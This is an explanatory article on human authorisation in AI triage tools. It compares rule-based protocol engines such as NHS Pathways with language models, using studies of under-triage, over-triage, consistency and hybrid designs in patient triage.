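# Human authorisation in AI triage and clinical decision support

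## How AI triage works and when it acts on a patient

AI triage is the use of artificial intelligence to sort patients by how urgently they need care and what kind of care they need. It is a branch of clinical decision support, which is software that gives information about a particular person to whoever decides on that person's care. The person deciding can be the patient as well as a clinician. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), defines clinical decision support to include symptom checkers and triage apps that patients use by themselves.

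Older systems mostly stopped at a warning or a recommendation. Newer ones interview the patient, write up the history for a doctor, book the appointment and, in a few places, renew a prescription. Some of these steps affect the patient directly, so health services have to decide which ones a human should authorise first. Authorisation is a decision by an accountable, qualified person to allow one specific action for one patient. This takes time, and there are many requests. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports that general practices in England received 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier.

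### What triage is for

Clinicians cannot see everyone at once, and many people who ask for help do not need to see a clinician. The outcome of triage is a disposition, such as calling an ambulance, seeing a doctor the same day or caring for oneself at home.

Telephone triage mainly directs callers to a service. England's NHS 111 line handles more than 50,000 calls a day. Call handlers without clinical training work through questions on a screen, and the answers lead to a disposition. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 24% of calls go straight to emergency care, 8% go to a service such as a general practice or pharmacy, and 15% end in self-care. About half pass to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically rings back and triages the caller again.

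In general practice, triage means that staff screen patients' requests and decide who should deal with each problem, by what means and how soon. In an emergency department, patients are already in the building, so triage mostly sets the order of treatment. The Emergency Severity Index, which most American emergency departments use, runs from level I for the most critically ill to level V.

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, which harms them by delaying care. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 patients with a brain haemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack, and classed more than a third as under-triaged. Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta waited about 48 minutes for an order for heart-slowing medicine, compared with 31 minutes for those triaged correctly,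 and spent about an hour longer in the department. For heart attacks, under-triage made almost no difference to how quickly staff ordered a heart tracing, probably because nurses in these departments follow a separate protocol for rapid heart tracings. This second check could make up for the triage error only because the patients had come to the hospital.

Over-triage, rating a patient as more urgent than the case warrants, harms more people but harms each of them less. *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* lists its effects as inefficiency, unnecessary referrals and excess medical treatment. Other patients also wait longer while staff attend to someone who could have waited.

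A triage service can usually miss fewer urgent cases by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Sexton and colleagues followed 98,946 NHS 111 calls that a call handler and then a clinician had triaged. Among callers who attended an emergency department within 24 hours, the call handlers had rated 93.5% as needing care within six hours, and the clinicians 80.4%. But the call handlers also raised more false alarms. Of the people they rated as needing care within two hours, 21% attended, compared with 46% for the clinicians.

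Such error rates depend heavily on which calls are counted. In 1,477 calls, the clinicians gave a non-urgent rating and a hospital admitted the patient within a day. Those were 1.5% of all calls, but 18.6% of the calls that preceded an admission. Admission is a rough marker of error, since most of these patients went home within a day. A cautious protocol can still miss urgent cases. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* reports that the Dutch telephone protocol for chest pain had a false-positive rate of 83% and still underestimated the urgency in 27% of patients with an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one) or another life-threatening event.

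There is little evidence on AI triage in real primary care. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies up to November 2025 and found four, with under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The studies defined these errors differently, so the rates can't be used to rank the tools. All four tools followed written rules or decision trees.

### From request to action in six steps

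A hypothetical 61-year-old man with high blood pressure uses his practice's app to ask for more tablets and mentions in passing that his jaw aches when he climbs stairs. The cause may be a bad tooth, but a jaw ache that comes on with effort can also be angina, which is pain from a heart muscle short of blood. That makes it a red flag, a symptom or finding that signals a possible emergency and should raise the urgency whatever else is true.

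Many patients with heart attacks do not have chest pain as their main complaint. In about a fifth of the major heart attacks that Sax and colleagues studied, chest pain was not among the first two complaints. *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration* reports that chest pain was not the primary recorded symptom in 24.2% of Danish emergency and helpline calls about heart attacks.

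His request can pass through six steps. Products differ in the order, and some leave steps out.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The patient's words, answers and photos | A transcript or completed form |
| Structured record | The transcript or form | Separate fields for symptom, trigger, duration, medicines |
| Protocol decision | The recorded fields | A proposed disposition |
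| History summary | The transcript, the fields and sometimes older notes | A short text for the person who decides |
| Authorisation | The summary and the proposed disposition | Approval, a change or a refusal |
| Action | The decision | A prescription, booking, message or closed request |

The **dialogue** may be a fixed form or a conversation with a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and does not produce its output from explicit rules. The man's jaw ache may go unrecorded at this stage because he doesn't mention it. HSSIB, England's official patient-safety investigator, looked at both free-text and question-and-answer forms in *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*. Free text lets patients describe what matters to them, but without prompts they may leave out what a clinician needs. Structured questions prompt them, but may follow a single symptom or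 problem, so a form about tablets may have nowhere to report a jaw ache.

Turning a patient's words into a structured record can remove an important detail. "Jaw aches on the stairs" might become "jaw pain", which omits the trigger and suggests a dental problem.

In many products, the **protocol decision** is made by a protocol engine, which is software that applies written clinical rules and always gives the same disposition for the same recorded answers. Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for situated AI-human decision making*, evaluated one such system in British general practice. Patients chose from around 100 questionnaires, and the rules suggested a team, type of contact and urgency. The developer designed the software to ignore reviews of existing medication, since these do not normally represent an acute need. However, a separate module compared any free text with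 an index of worrying phrases, allowing for near matches, and could raise the urgency of any type of request, including these reviews. In a system like this, the man's jaw ache could raise the urgency of his request only if his wording came close enough to a phrase in the index. Wilson and colleagues saw possible savings in staff time but no evidence of a change in accuracy.

A **history summary** can omit the ache, or put it last under the heading "repeat prescription". It can also lack facts the patient gave on another day. HSSIB describes a patient who mentioned a history of skin cancer in one online request but not in the next, which reported that the skin problem was getting worse. Administrative staff assumed the patient was already under follow-up and marked the second request as routine. Two weeks later a doctor suspected a more aggressive cancer, and the patient needed complex surgery.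 HSSIB's account doesn't mention AI, but a summary written from the second request alone would also have lacked the history of skin cancer.

At **authorisation**, much depends on who reviews the case and what they look at. *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in Emergency Triage* describes an emergency-department system under development that produces a report for a practitioner to approve, amend or reject. The practitioner then goes through the assessment with the patient. In the system that Wilson and colleagues studied, staff could accept the whole suggestion with one click. Some practices gave that task to doctors, others to administrative staff with clinical support. A click is not authorisation if the person clicking is not qualified to judge the case. A qualified reviewer may also click too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when the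 evidence or one's own judgement should have overruled it.

Whether anyone gets another chance to notice the man's sentence about the stairs depends on the **action**. If it is an appointment, he will meet a clinician who may ask how he has been. If the software renews the prescription and closes the request, he has his tablets and nobody has a reason to open the file containing that sentence.

### When a disposition is an action

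The same output can be advice or an action, depending on who receives it and what happens next. If it is advice, the recipient still decides what to do, whether that is a clinician or a patient who asked for help, often because they could not judge the problem themselves. An action with direct clinical effect changes a patient's care without a further decision by anyone else, as when software issues a prescription. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* draws the line between drafting hospital orders for a clinician to approve and placing them, which is the greater power.

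One tool can do several of these things. PATCHS, an online consultation system for general practice, flags urgent cases to staff and tells patients what to do next, such as attend an emergency department. The ISRCTN-registered trial *AI triage in general practice* switches off both functions in its control group, so a difference between the groups would not by itself show whether the flag or the advice caused it.

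*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* puts patient information in a lower risk tier than clinical decision support because it does not directly drive clinical decisions. That is reasonable for general health information, but a disposition is harder to fit into the scheme. If the software wrongly sends the man to an emergency department, a nurse will assess him there and can correct the mistake. If it wrongly tells him to stay at home, he may see nobody. He can ignore the advice, and some people do, but the software has in effect made the final decision, without anyone with clinical training judging that he can safely wait.

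Human-run telephone triage gives some idea of the stakes. Sexton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 11% of patients who received self-care advice attended an emergency department within 48 hours, and hospitals admitted 37% of those, or about 4% of everyone given that advice. Some may have become worse only after the call, so these admissions were not necessarily all triage errors. But the figure leaves out anyone who followed the advice and came to harm at home.

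Even in a national programme, it can be unclear whether a self-care disposition acts on the patient directly or goes to a clinician first. The NHS App in England is getting an AI triage tool that should reach more than 200,000 people within a year and all users by April 2028. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool either directs patients to a service, with self-care advice among the options, or gives clinicians the information to prioritise care. This wording leaves room for dispositions that no clinician has seen. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), however, says that in the pilot the tool writes a summary and a clinician reviews it before the patient hears about next steps. The pilot's headline result, a 29% cut in telephone queues, does not resolve the difference because it measures access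 rather than safety.

Booking an appointment can be an action too, because it fixes how long a patient waits. A routine blood-pressure review in three weeks' time, for example, would be a bad booking for a man with angina. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, a programme that promotes new health technology, describes the product Smart Triage as fully autonomous, with no intervention from practice staff or clinicians in triage or scheduling. The supplier's account, Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026), stresses that the product follows protocols that clinicians have defined. The two descriptions are compatible, because clinicians approve the rules in advance but nobody authorises the individual booking. That makes the booking a delegated action, one that a system may take within set limits without authorisation of the individual case. More than a million patients can already book this way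 through the NHS App, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026).

### In, on and out of the loop

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for human control over such systems. AMIA's policy paper calls it "widely endorsed but poorly defined", and a good deal of confusion comes from using it for any arrangement with a person somewhere nearby. The diagram in AMIA's *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* separates three relations:

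- A human **in the loop** approves before the system acts.
- A human **on the loop** watches while the system acts, and can intervene.
- With the human **out of the loop**, the system decides and acts without human review.

Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use similar categories and usefully require the human to be a member of the health system's staff. A patient who decides whether to follow the advice does not count, since otherwise every chatbot would have a human in the loop.

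The relations differ mainly in when review happens. A human in the loop reviews every case before the action (prior review). A human on the loop may review every case after the action (later review) or only some cases (sampled review). Suppose the software renews the man's prescription at eleven at night and a pharmacist reads the exchange the next afternoon. The pharmacist can still telephone him about his jaw, but whether the call comes soon enough depends on what happens to his heart in the meantime. This is why Poursoltan and colleagues ask whether staff using such systems detect errors while they can still be corrected. They also note that when software talks to patients, it may not be feasible to review every reply before it is sent, since a clinician is not present in each conversation.

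Even their most automated arrangement keeps some staff involved. The system handles routine cases and escalates the rest, either to a human or to a more urgent level of care. This protects the man only if the record still mentions his jaw ache when the system applies the escalation rule. If the structured record contains only a request for tablets, nothing triggers escalation, and the staff who take difficult cases will never see his.

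A service can also involve humans differently at different steps. The man's doctor might be in the loop for prescriptions, approving each one personally, while nobody reviews the chat in which the software told him that his jaw sounded like a dental problem.

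## Triage by fixed protocol and triage by language model

How closely a human needs to check a disposition depends on how often the software gets it wrong and whether anyone can predict which cases it will get wrong. Protocol engines and language models differ in both respects. Clinicians write a protocol engine's rules beforehand, so testers can work out what it will do with any set of recorded answers. A language model can respond to things no rule-writer anticipated, but testers can only try it on examples and count the errors. Many products now combine the two, but their weaknesses are easier to see separately.

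### How a protocol engine reaches a disposition

NHS Pathways is the software that call handlers use on every NHS 111 call, and half of England's ambulance services use it too. It sorts symptoms by urgency and doesn't diagnose. NHS Pathways' *How it works* describes its three modules.

A call starts in Module 0 with questions about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits. This module also covers a few conditions that callers tend to name correctly, such as a heart attack or stroke. If an answer is serious enough, the software triggers an ambulance and the questions stop. Otherwise the call handler moves to Module 1 and selects the patient's main or worst symptom on a map of the body. Each answer then determines the next question, until the call reaches a disposition or passes to a clinician. The most dangerous possibilities come first, so a long series of questions generally means a milder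 problem. Only trained clinicians can open Module 2, where they recheck earlier assessments and take over calls too complex for a call handler.

Rules of this kind fit into a decision table. The one below is a much simplified example for chest and jaw pain. The software works down the rows and stops at the first "yes".

| Row | Question | Disposition if yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the patient unconscious, choking, having a fit or struggling to breathe? | Emergency ambulance |
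| 2 | Is there chest pain that is crushing, tight or heavy, or that spreads to the arm, jaw, neck or back? | Emergency ambulance |
| 3 | Has the patient had such pain in the last 24 hours? | Emergency ambulance |
| 4 | Is there any other chest pain? | Speak to a clinician immediately |
| 5 | Is the patient over 35, with a new ache in the arm, neck, jaw or shoulder that doesn't spread? | Speak to a clinician within an hour |
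| 6 | Does discomfort in the neck, shoulders, jaw or arms come on with effort and ease with rest? | See a clinician the same day |
| 7 | None of these | Routine appointment or dentist |

Row 1 follows Module 0. The red flags in row 2 and the immediate advice in row 4 come from the *Chest Pain Protocol* (2021) that TEWV, an NHS mental-health trust, wrote for its staff. Rows 3 and 5 are based on a July update from NHS Pathways (2024). Row 6 uses the definition of anginal pain from NICE, England's guideline body, as reproduced for emergency doctors in RCEMLearning's *Systematic Approach*. The same-day disposition in row 6 is hypothetical, and real protocols include many more questions, so the table is not a guide to treatment.

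The engine could give the man with the jaw ache three different dispositions while following its rules correctly each time. If the ache began last week, row 5 applies and a clinician should speak to him within an hour. If he has had it for three months, it is no longer new, but row 6 applies as long as the record says that the ache comes on when he climbs stairs and eases when he stops. If the record contains only "jaw pain, three months", row 7 applies and the software suggests a dentist.

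### Testing, versions and audit

Six yes-or-no questions allow 2⁶ = 64 sets of answers. A tester can run all 64 and check, for example, that every set with a "yes" in row 2 leads to an ambulance. Twenty questions allow about a million sets, which a computer can still run quickly. A national system is much bigger, but testers can check one pathway at a time.

This kind of test shows that the software follows its rules, but it can't show that the rules are right. It would not have found the problems in rows 5 and 3. Before the July 2024 update, some routes through NHS Pathways could give a patient over 35 with a new jaw ache a less urgent disposition than a call within an hour, although other routes already set that minimum. In row 3, a question about the previous 24 hours was added because the existing one asked only about pain that was spreading now, so a patient whose pain had eased before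 the call could be left out of the ambulance route.

Once clinicians find a bad rule, they can change it for every later patient. Each release of NHS Pathways has a number and a list of clinical changes, and users must complete training on a release before they use it on live calls. If a patient comes to harm, an investigator who has the release number and the recorded answers can rerun the case and see which rule produced the disposition.

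Written rules also make trade-offs visible, so people who disagree with a choice can find the rule and object to it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the clinical team behind the system had to decide how it should respond to low readings on home oxygen monitors. NHS Pathways describes how they weighed missed emergencies against needless ambulances, which would keep crews from other callers. A reading of 92% or less led to an emergency ambulance, and 93–94% led to further questions. A later release lowered the urgency for some painless skin lumps, and NHS Pathways states that one purpose was to ease demand on primary care.

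### Where fixed rules fail

A rule treats everyone who gives the same answers alike. Many people over 35 with a new ache in the jaw or shoulder have a bad tooth or a strained muscle, but under row 5 they all speak to a clinician within an hour. More questions would separate some of them from the patients with heart trouble, but each extra question takes time and callers may misunderstand it.

The wording of a question matters because the software receives only the answer. Call handlers using NHS Pathways used to ask whether the caller had a diagnosis of a condition that could make an infection very serious. This was judged too demanding, so they now ask whether anyone has told the patient that an infection might be very serious. Some callers who would have answered "no" to the old question may well answer "yes" to the new one, even though their illness and the software's rules are the same.

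Several complaints at once are harder to triage, because Module 1 needs a main or worst symptom to choose a pathway. When a caller has no single worst symptom, the call handler should ask a clinician for advice. This is sensible on the telephone, but it works only if someone notices that there is more than one complaint. The man in the app has named tablets as his main concern. TEWV's protocol wouldn't help him either, since it starts when a patient has chest pain. It lists pain spreading to the jaw as a red flag, but a jaw ache alone doesn't start the protocol.

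The engine also cannot detect a wrong answer in the record. A call handler may mishear, a patient may tap the wrong button, or the record may omit a detail such as the stairs. The engine then applies its rules correctly to wrong information. An audit of the dispositions alone will pass such a case, so auditors also need the recording or the patient's original words.

### How accurate protocol triage is

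The best figures for NHS Pathways come from Sexton and colleagues' large study of real NHS 111 callers. Call handlers using the protocol missed fewer urgent cases than clinicians but raised more false alarms, and the gap was widest at the most urgent levels. Among 3,003 callers whom emergency department staff later rated as needing immediate or very urgent care, call handlers had rated 52.5% as needing care within an hour, and clinicians 23.2%. But among callers who did not go to an emergency department, call handlers had given about a third that same rating, and clinicians 2.3%.

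This comparison probably overstates how well the clinicians did. They spoke to the patients last, and callers are more likely to go to hospital if a nurse has just told them to, which then counts as a correct rating by the nurse. The study also excluded callers whom the protocol directed straight to an ambulance or to self-care, because no clinician triaged them again. The figures therefore provide little evidence about the protocol's most and least urgent dispositions.

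Attendance is an imperfect measure of need. Lewis, Stone and colleagues linked 3.6 million calls to emergency department records in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (2021), the source of the earlier figure on patients who went to hospital despite self-care advice. Fewer than 70% of the patients whom the service sent to emergency care attended.

Death and organ support are less ambiguous outcomes. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* followed 40,261 people who contacted NHS 111 with suspected Covid-19 in 2020. Within 30 days, 1,200 of them had died or needed organ support. The service had rated 890 of those (74.2%) as needing an ambulance or urgent assessment, and had given the other 310 self-care advice or a non-urgent assessment. Callers in this less urgent group had a risk of about 1.3%, compared with 3% for all callers, so the protocol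 separated people by risk, but not sharply. Some of the 310 probably got worse only after the call, and NHS Pathways assesses only the symptoms present at the time.

A written protocol loses much of its consistency when a person has to interpret it, as nurses do when they apply the Emergency Severity Index. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave the same level as a physician to 53.1% of children. The language model ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians for 76.1%, and Grok 3 for 47.0%. The physicians' ratings were judgements too, so these figures measure agreement with physicians rather than whether a rating was correct.

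### Language models on clear emergencies

A language model produces its answer a piece at a time, choosing each piece from those its training makes probable after the text so far, instead of completing a list of questions and consulting a table. This lets it handle "my jaw plays up on the stairs" without a rule for that phrase. But testers can't try every possible message, and nobody can trace a bad answer to a rule.

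Most tests use vignettes, short written cases for which doctors have agreed on the right disposition. Three studies from autumn 2026 each tested fairly recent models on vignettes from one specialty.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, worded as a patient would type them. A third of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

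In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave six models 50 vignettes in Chinese, half of them emergencies such as a twisted testicle or an infected, blocked kidney. Some vignettes contained misleading reassurance. They gave each model every vignette three times, in separate conversations.

For *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* (2026), Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues wrote 20 vignettes about side effects of gynaecological cancer treatment. They asked three systems how to advise each patient and whether she could stay at home. Three consultants had rated 12 of the cases as needing urgent same-day assessment.

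| Study | Models and test date | Urgent cases | Urgent cases rated too low | Consistent when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 (July 2026) | 50 | 8%, 16%, 22% | 94%, 89%, 85% |
| Cai and colleagues | Six, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 (August 2026) | 25, three times each | 0% to 6.7% | 78% to 96% |
| Psilopatis and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini Flash 3.6, OpenEvidence (September 2026) | 12 | 0% | Not tested |

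OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so these figures already describe an earlier generation.

The models recognised most emergencies, and nearly all of them in two of the three specialties. They were worse at identifying people who could wait. In the urological study, the weakest model correctly identified only 51.5% of the home-observation cases. In the cancer study, all three systems sent a patient with a persistent cough, and another too tired to work, for same-day assessment when the consultants thought a review within 24 hours was enough. Overall accuracy in that study was 70% to 80%, but a system that told every patient to come in the same day would have scored 60%.

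The perfect result on urgent cancer cases also warrants some caution. Psilopatis and colleagues built the vignettes from the headings of the same triage tool that the consultants used to rate them, so the danger signs were probably easy to spot. There were also only twelve urgent cases, and a model that misses one urgent case in five would still get all twelve right about 7% of the time.

A response can recommend the right triage category and still contain unsafe advice. Cai and colleagues found that 89% of the models' responses gave the right category, but 28 of 900 (3.1%) contained dangerous errors, meaning errors that could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment.

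It's hard to say why breathing problems produced more missed emergencies than urological ones, because the models, languages and marking schemes all differed. Cai and colleagues suggest that striking features, such as the sudden pain of a twisted testicle, may prompt a model to recommend hospital. Breathlessness and wheeze occur in both mild and severe illness, and the urgency depends on how bad they are and how they are changing. The most widely reported test of a health chatbot is consistent with this explanation.

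### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for the public, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played the symptoms up or down (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The chatbot, which ran on a version of gpt-5-mini, had to choose one of four levels, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now.

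The chatbot chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%. That figure, which made headlines, rests on only four vignettes about two conditions, asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot often mentioned the warning sign in its explanation and then gave a reason to discount it, such as the patient still speaking in full sentences. It missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook cases, including stroke and meningitis.

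The language model's responses sometimes changed with details that should have made no difference. In one vignette about a patient with thoughts of suicide, a crisis line banner appeared in all 16 responses, but in none of the 16 once the researchers added normal laboratory results. A remark such as a friend's reassurance changed the disposition more often in borderline cases, from 3.3% of responses to 13.3%, although nearly all the changed dispositions were still clinically acceptable. A protocol engine would ignore such a remark unless its protocol included a question about it.

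Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test required a single-letter answer and told the chatbot not to ask questions. They gave the same four emergency vignettes, in their basic versions, to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, the models chose too low a level in 17% of responses. When they reworded the cases as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. With the same reworded cases and a one-letter answer, it was 21%.

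The free-text answers explain much of this. Every answer scored as not urgent enough told the patient to see someone that day, and many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a test for acid was high. The scale had no level for same-day care, so the language models judging the answers had to record this advice as a visit within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who checked a sample of the answers usually agreed with the judges about what the models had recommended, but often disagreed with the original study about what the patient needed.

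The replication makes the 52% figure a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it, and it had chosen "24 to 48 hours" for patients whom three physicians wanted in hospital. The advice to "get seen today, and go to hospital if the test is high" may work well for a patient with a test kit and someone to drive them, but the condition doesn't protect a patient who reads only the first half and goes to bed.

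### Repeatable and correct

A common worry is that language models may give different advice to two patients with the same problem. A developer can reduce this variation, but a test in Japanese shows that this may do little for safety. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the symptoms of invented patients. The model had to choose one of ten actions, from resting to calling an ambulance. The urgent cases came from six scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or bleeding that was hard to stop. In five of these, only the emergency department or an ambulance was acceptable.

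Harada ran the cases at two settings of "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At 1.0 the model sometimes picks less probable words, while at 0 it nearly always picks the most probable one. Harada then measured agreement between runs, roughly the share of repeated runs that gave the most common action for the same case.

| Urgent cases, by prompt style | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0 |
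|---|---|---|
| Agreement between runs, narrative prompt | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Agreement between runs, structured prompt | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Action not urgent enough, narrative prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Action not urgent enough, structured prompt | 99.7% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0, the model's answers were about twice as repeatable, but it missed the red flags just as often. Its most common advice for the sudden headache was self-care. Forcing the output into a fixed format did not change this either.

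If a case has only two possible answers and the model gets it wrong with probability *p*, two runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 1 if the model is always right or always wrong. With ten possible actions, a model can give different answers across runs and be wrong every time. This happened at the higher temperature, where the model chose several different actions that were all too weak. Lowering the temperature made it choose one of them consistently.

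The 100% figure is a poor guide to how other models would perform. Harada's prompts told the model to act as a layperson, not a clinician, so some of its answers may have been guesses about what an ordinary person would do. No panel of clinicians had agreed on which actions were acceptable, and the model was small and already old. It made no serious errors on the mild cases, but the acceptable range for those cases covered eight of the ten actions, so a model that never recommended an emergency department would also have made none. None of this affects the comparison between the two temperatures, which used the same cases, prompts and marking.

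Running a model several times can help when its errors vary between runs. In the study by Cai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 missed the emergency in 5 of 75 responses, and the misses fell on 3 of the 25 vignettes. The model can have missed at most one of those vignettes in all three runs. A service that always acted on the most urgent of the three answers would therefore have missed at most one of the 25 emergencies, but it would have raised more false alarms. The same method would have caught almost none of the errors made by the model in Harada's test.

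Asking a model how sure it is does not reliably identify the cases that a clinician should review. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) collected 1,665 confidence ratings. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of them, including for all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underestimated. A service that sent only low-confidence cases to a clinician would have sent none of those 23.

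A protocol engine gives the same answer to the same inputs every time, so it also repeats its mistakes, as the old jaw-ache rule did until July 2024. But people could read that rule and replace it, and they knew which callers the change would affect. A language model has no such rule to replace, even at a temperature of 0. The developer can change the instructions or retrain the model, but must then test it again to find out what else has changed. A service that relies on a public chatbot may not know when the developer has changed it. Xiao and colleagues could see only the model name on the screen, so they could not tell whether the company had altered the system between their two rounds of testing.

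### What written cases leave out

A vignette already contains the relevant facts, whereas in a real conversation the patient has to mention them or the software has to ask. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this difference in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked each to decide what care was needed and which conditions might be responsible. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group used their usual sources, mostly a search engine or a health website.

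When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a disposition and worse at naming a relevant condition.

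The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between the people and the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something important, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but they also mentioned several wrong ones, and people were poor at picking out the relevant one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and one got advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

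The experiment ran in autumn 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Newer models know more medicine and may ask better questions. But a lack of medical knowledge wasn't the main cause of the problem in 2024, so higher scores on vignettes are weak evidence that the problem has gone. The participants were also acting out a scenario. Someone in real pain might describe it better because they have felt it, or worse because they are frightened.

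Simulated patients are a cheaper alternative to recruiting people. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient, and the simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, well above the rate for real participants. The simulated patients' results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. A simulation's design can also rule out ordinary human answers. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which tested triage tools for emergency patients, the simulated patient could not reply "not sure" to one of the tools. Its cases came from clinical notes, in which a doctor has already chosen which parts of the patient's story to record.

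Even when a patient gives all the relevant facts, they emerge gradually. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models conversations between a nurse and a patient in stages and asked for a triage level at five points. They measured agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, with larger errors counting for more. The best model scored 0.295, while three clinicians who read the same conversations scored between 0.887 and 0.929. The models had done much better with completed records. In conversations, they gave too much weight to the first complaint and too little to what the patient said afterwards.

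These conversations were also written, and a language model had produced most of them, but the finding is still directly relevant to the man with the jaw ache. A vignette would probably give his age, the stairs and the ache in one short paragraph, and most current models might well recognise possible angina, whereas in the app he first says that he needs more tablets.

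## Joining a language model to a protocol engine

A protocol engine can't find a jaw ache in a message about tablets. A language model usually can, but it may then give the ache too little weight, as the models did with later evidence in the staged conversations of Srirag and colleagues. The researchers also removed the opening complaint from simulated conversations with the most critically ill patients and asked two models to list the red flags in what was left. The two lists shared an average of 3.8 red flags per case, so the models had not simply overlooked the later evidence.

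This is a reason to have a model collect the facts and use written rules to interpret them. This arrangement is one of four ways to join the two, which differ in which part can raise or lower the urgency.

| Design | What sets the disposition | What can raise or lower it | When the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fills in the record and the engine decides | The engine's rules | A wrong or missing entry by the model, in either direction | No disagreement is visible, because the model gives no disposition |
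| The model chooses a protocol and asks its questions | The chosen protocol | The choice of protocol and the reading of each reply, in either direction | As above, though an uncertain reply can prompt another question |
| The model decides and rules check the result | The model, unless a rule applies | The model in either direction, the rules usually only upwards | The rule wins if one applies, otherwise the model's answer stands |
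| Both decide | The more urgent answer | Either can raise it, and neither can lower the other's | The more urgent answer stands |

### The model fills in the record and the engine decides

Noora Health, a non-profit organisation, receives more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp from families in India, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. Its nurses need to find the emergencies quickly. At first a language model judged each message with the help of a list of danger signs. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, describe the system that replaced it:

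1. A language model translates the message into English.
2. The model picks out symptoms from a list of 184 that clinicians drew up, along with context such as the stage of pregnancy.
3. An engine applies the clinicians' rules, 231 at the outset, and labels the message as an emergency or not.
4. A nurse sees the label and can override it.

Some rules need only one symptom, such as a seizure, while others need a combination. For example, burning urination in pregnancy counts as an emergency only with fever, and reduced movement of the baby only after the first three months.

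Only the engine and the nurse can set the urgency, but the model strongly influences it. Leaving out a symptom may lower the urgency, and recording one that nobody has may raise it. In one validation message, a pregnant woman asked what to do if there was swelling on her baby's lungs. The model recorded breathing difficulty as if the mother had it, and the engine flagged an emergency. The engine could not detect the error because it received the list of symptoms but not the question.

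On 427 test messages, including 147 emergencies, the new system found 81.0% of the emergencies, compared with 56.5% for the old one. False alarms made up 38% of its flags, slightly more than before. Nearly all the improvement came from writing the rules down. The same model found 83.7% when it received the rules and applied them itself, but the test was too small to show a real difference between the two.

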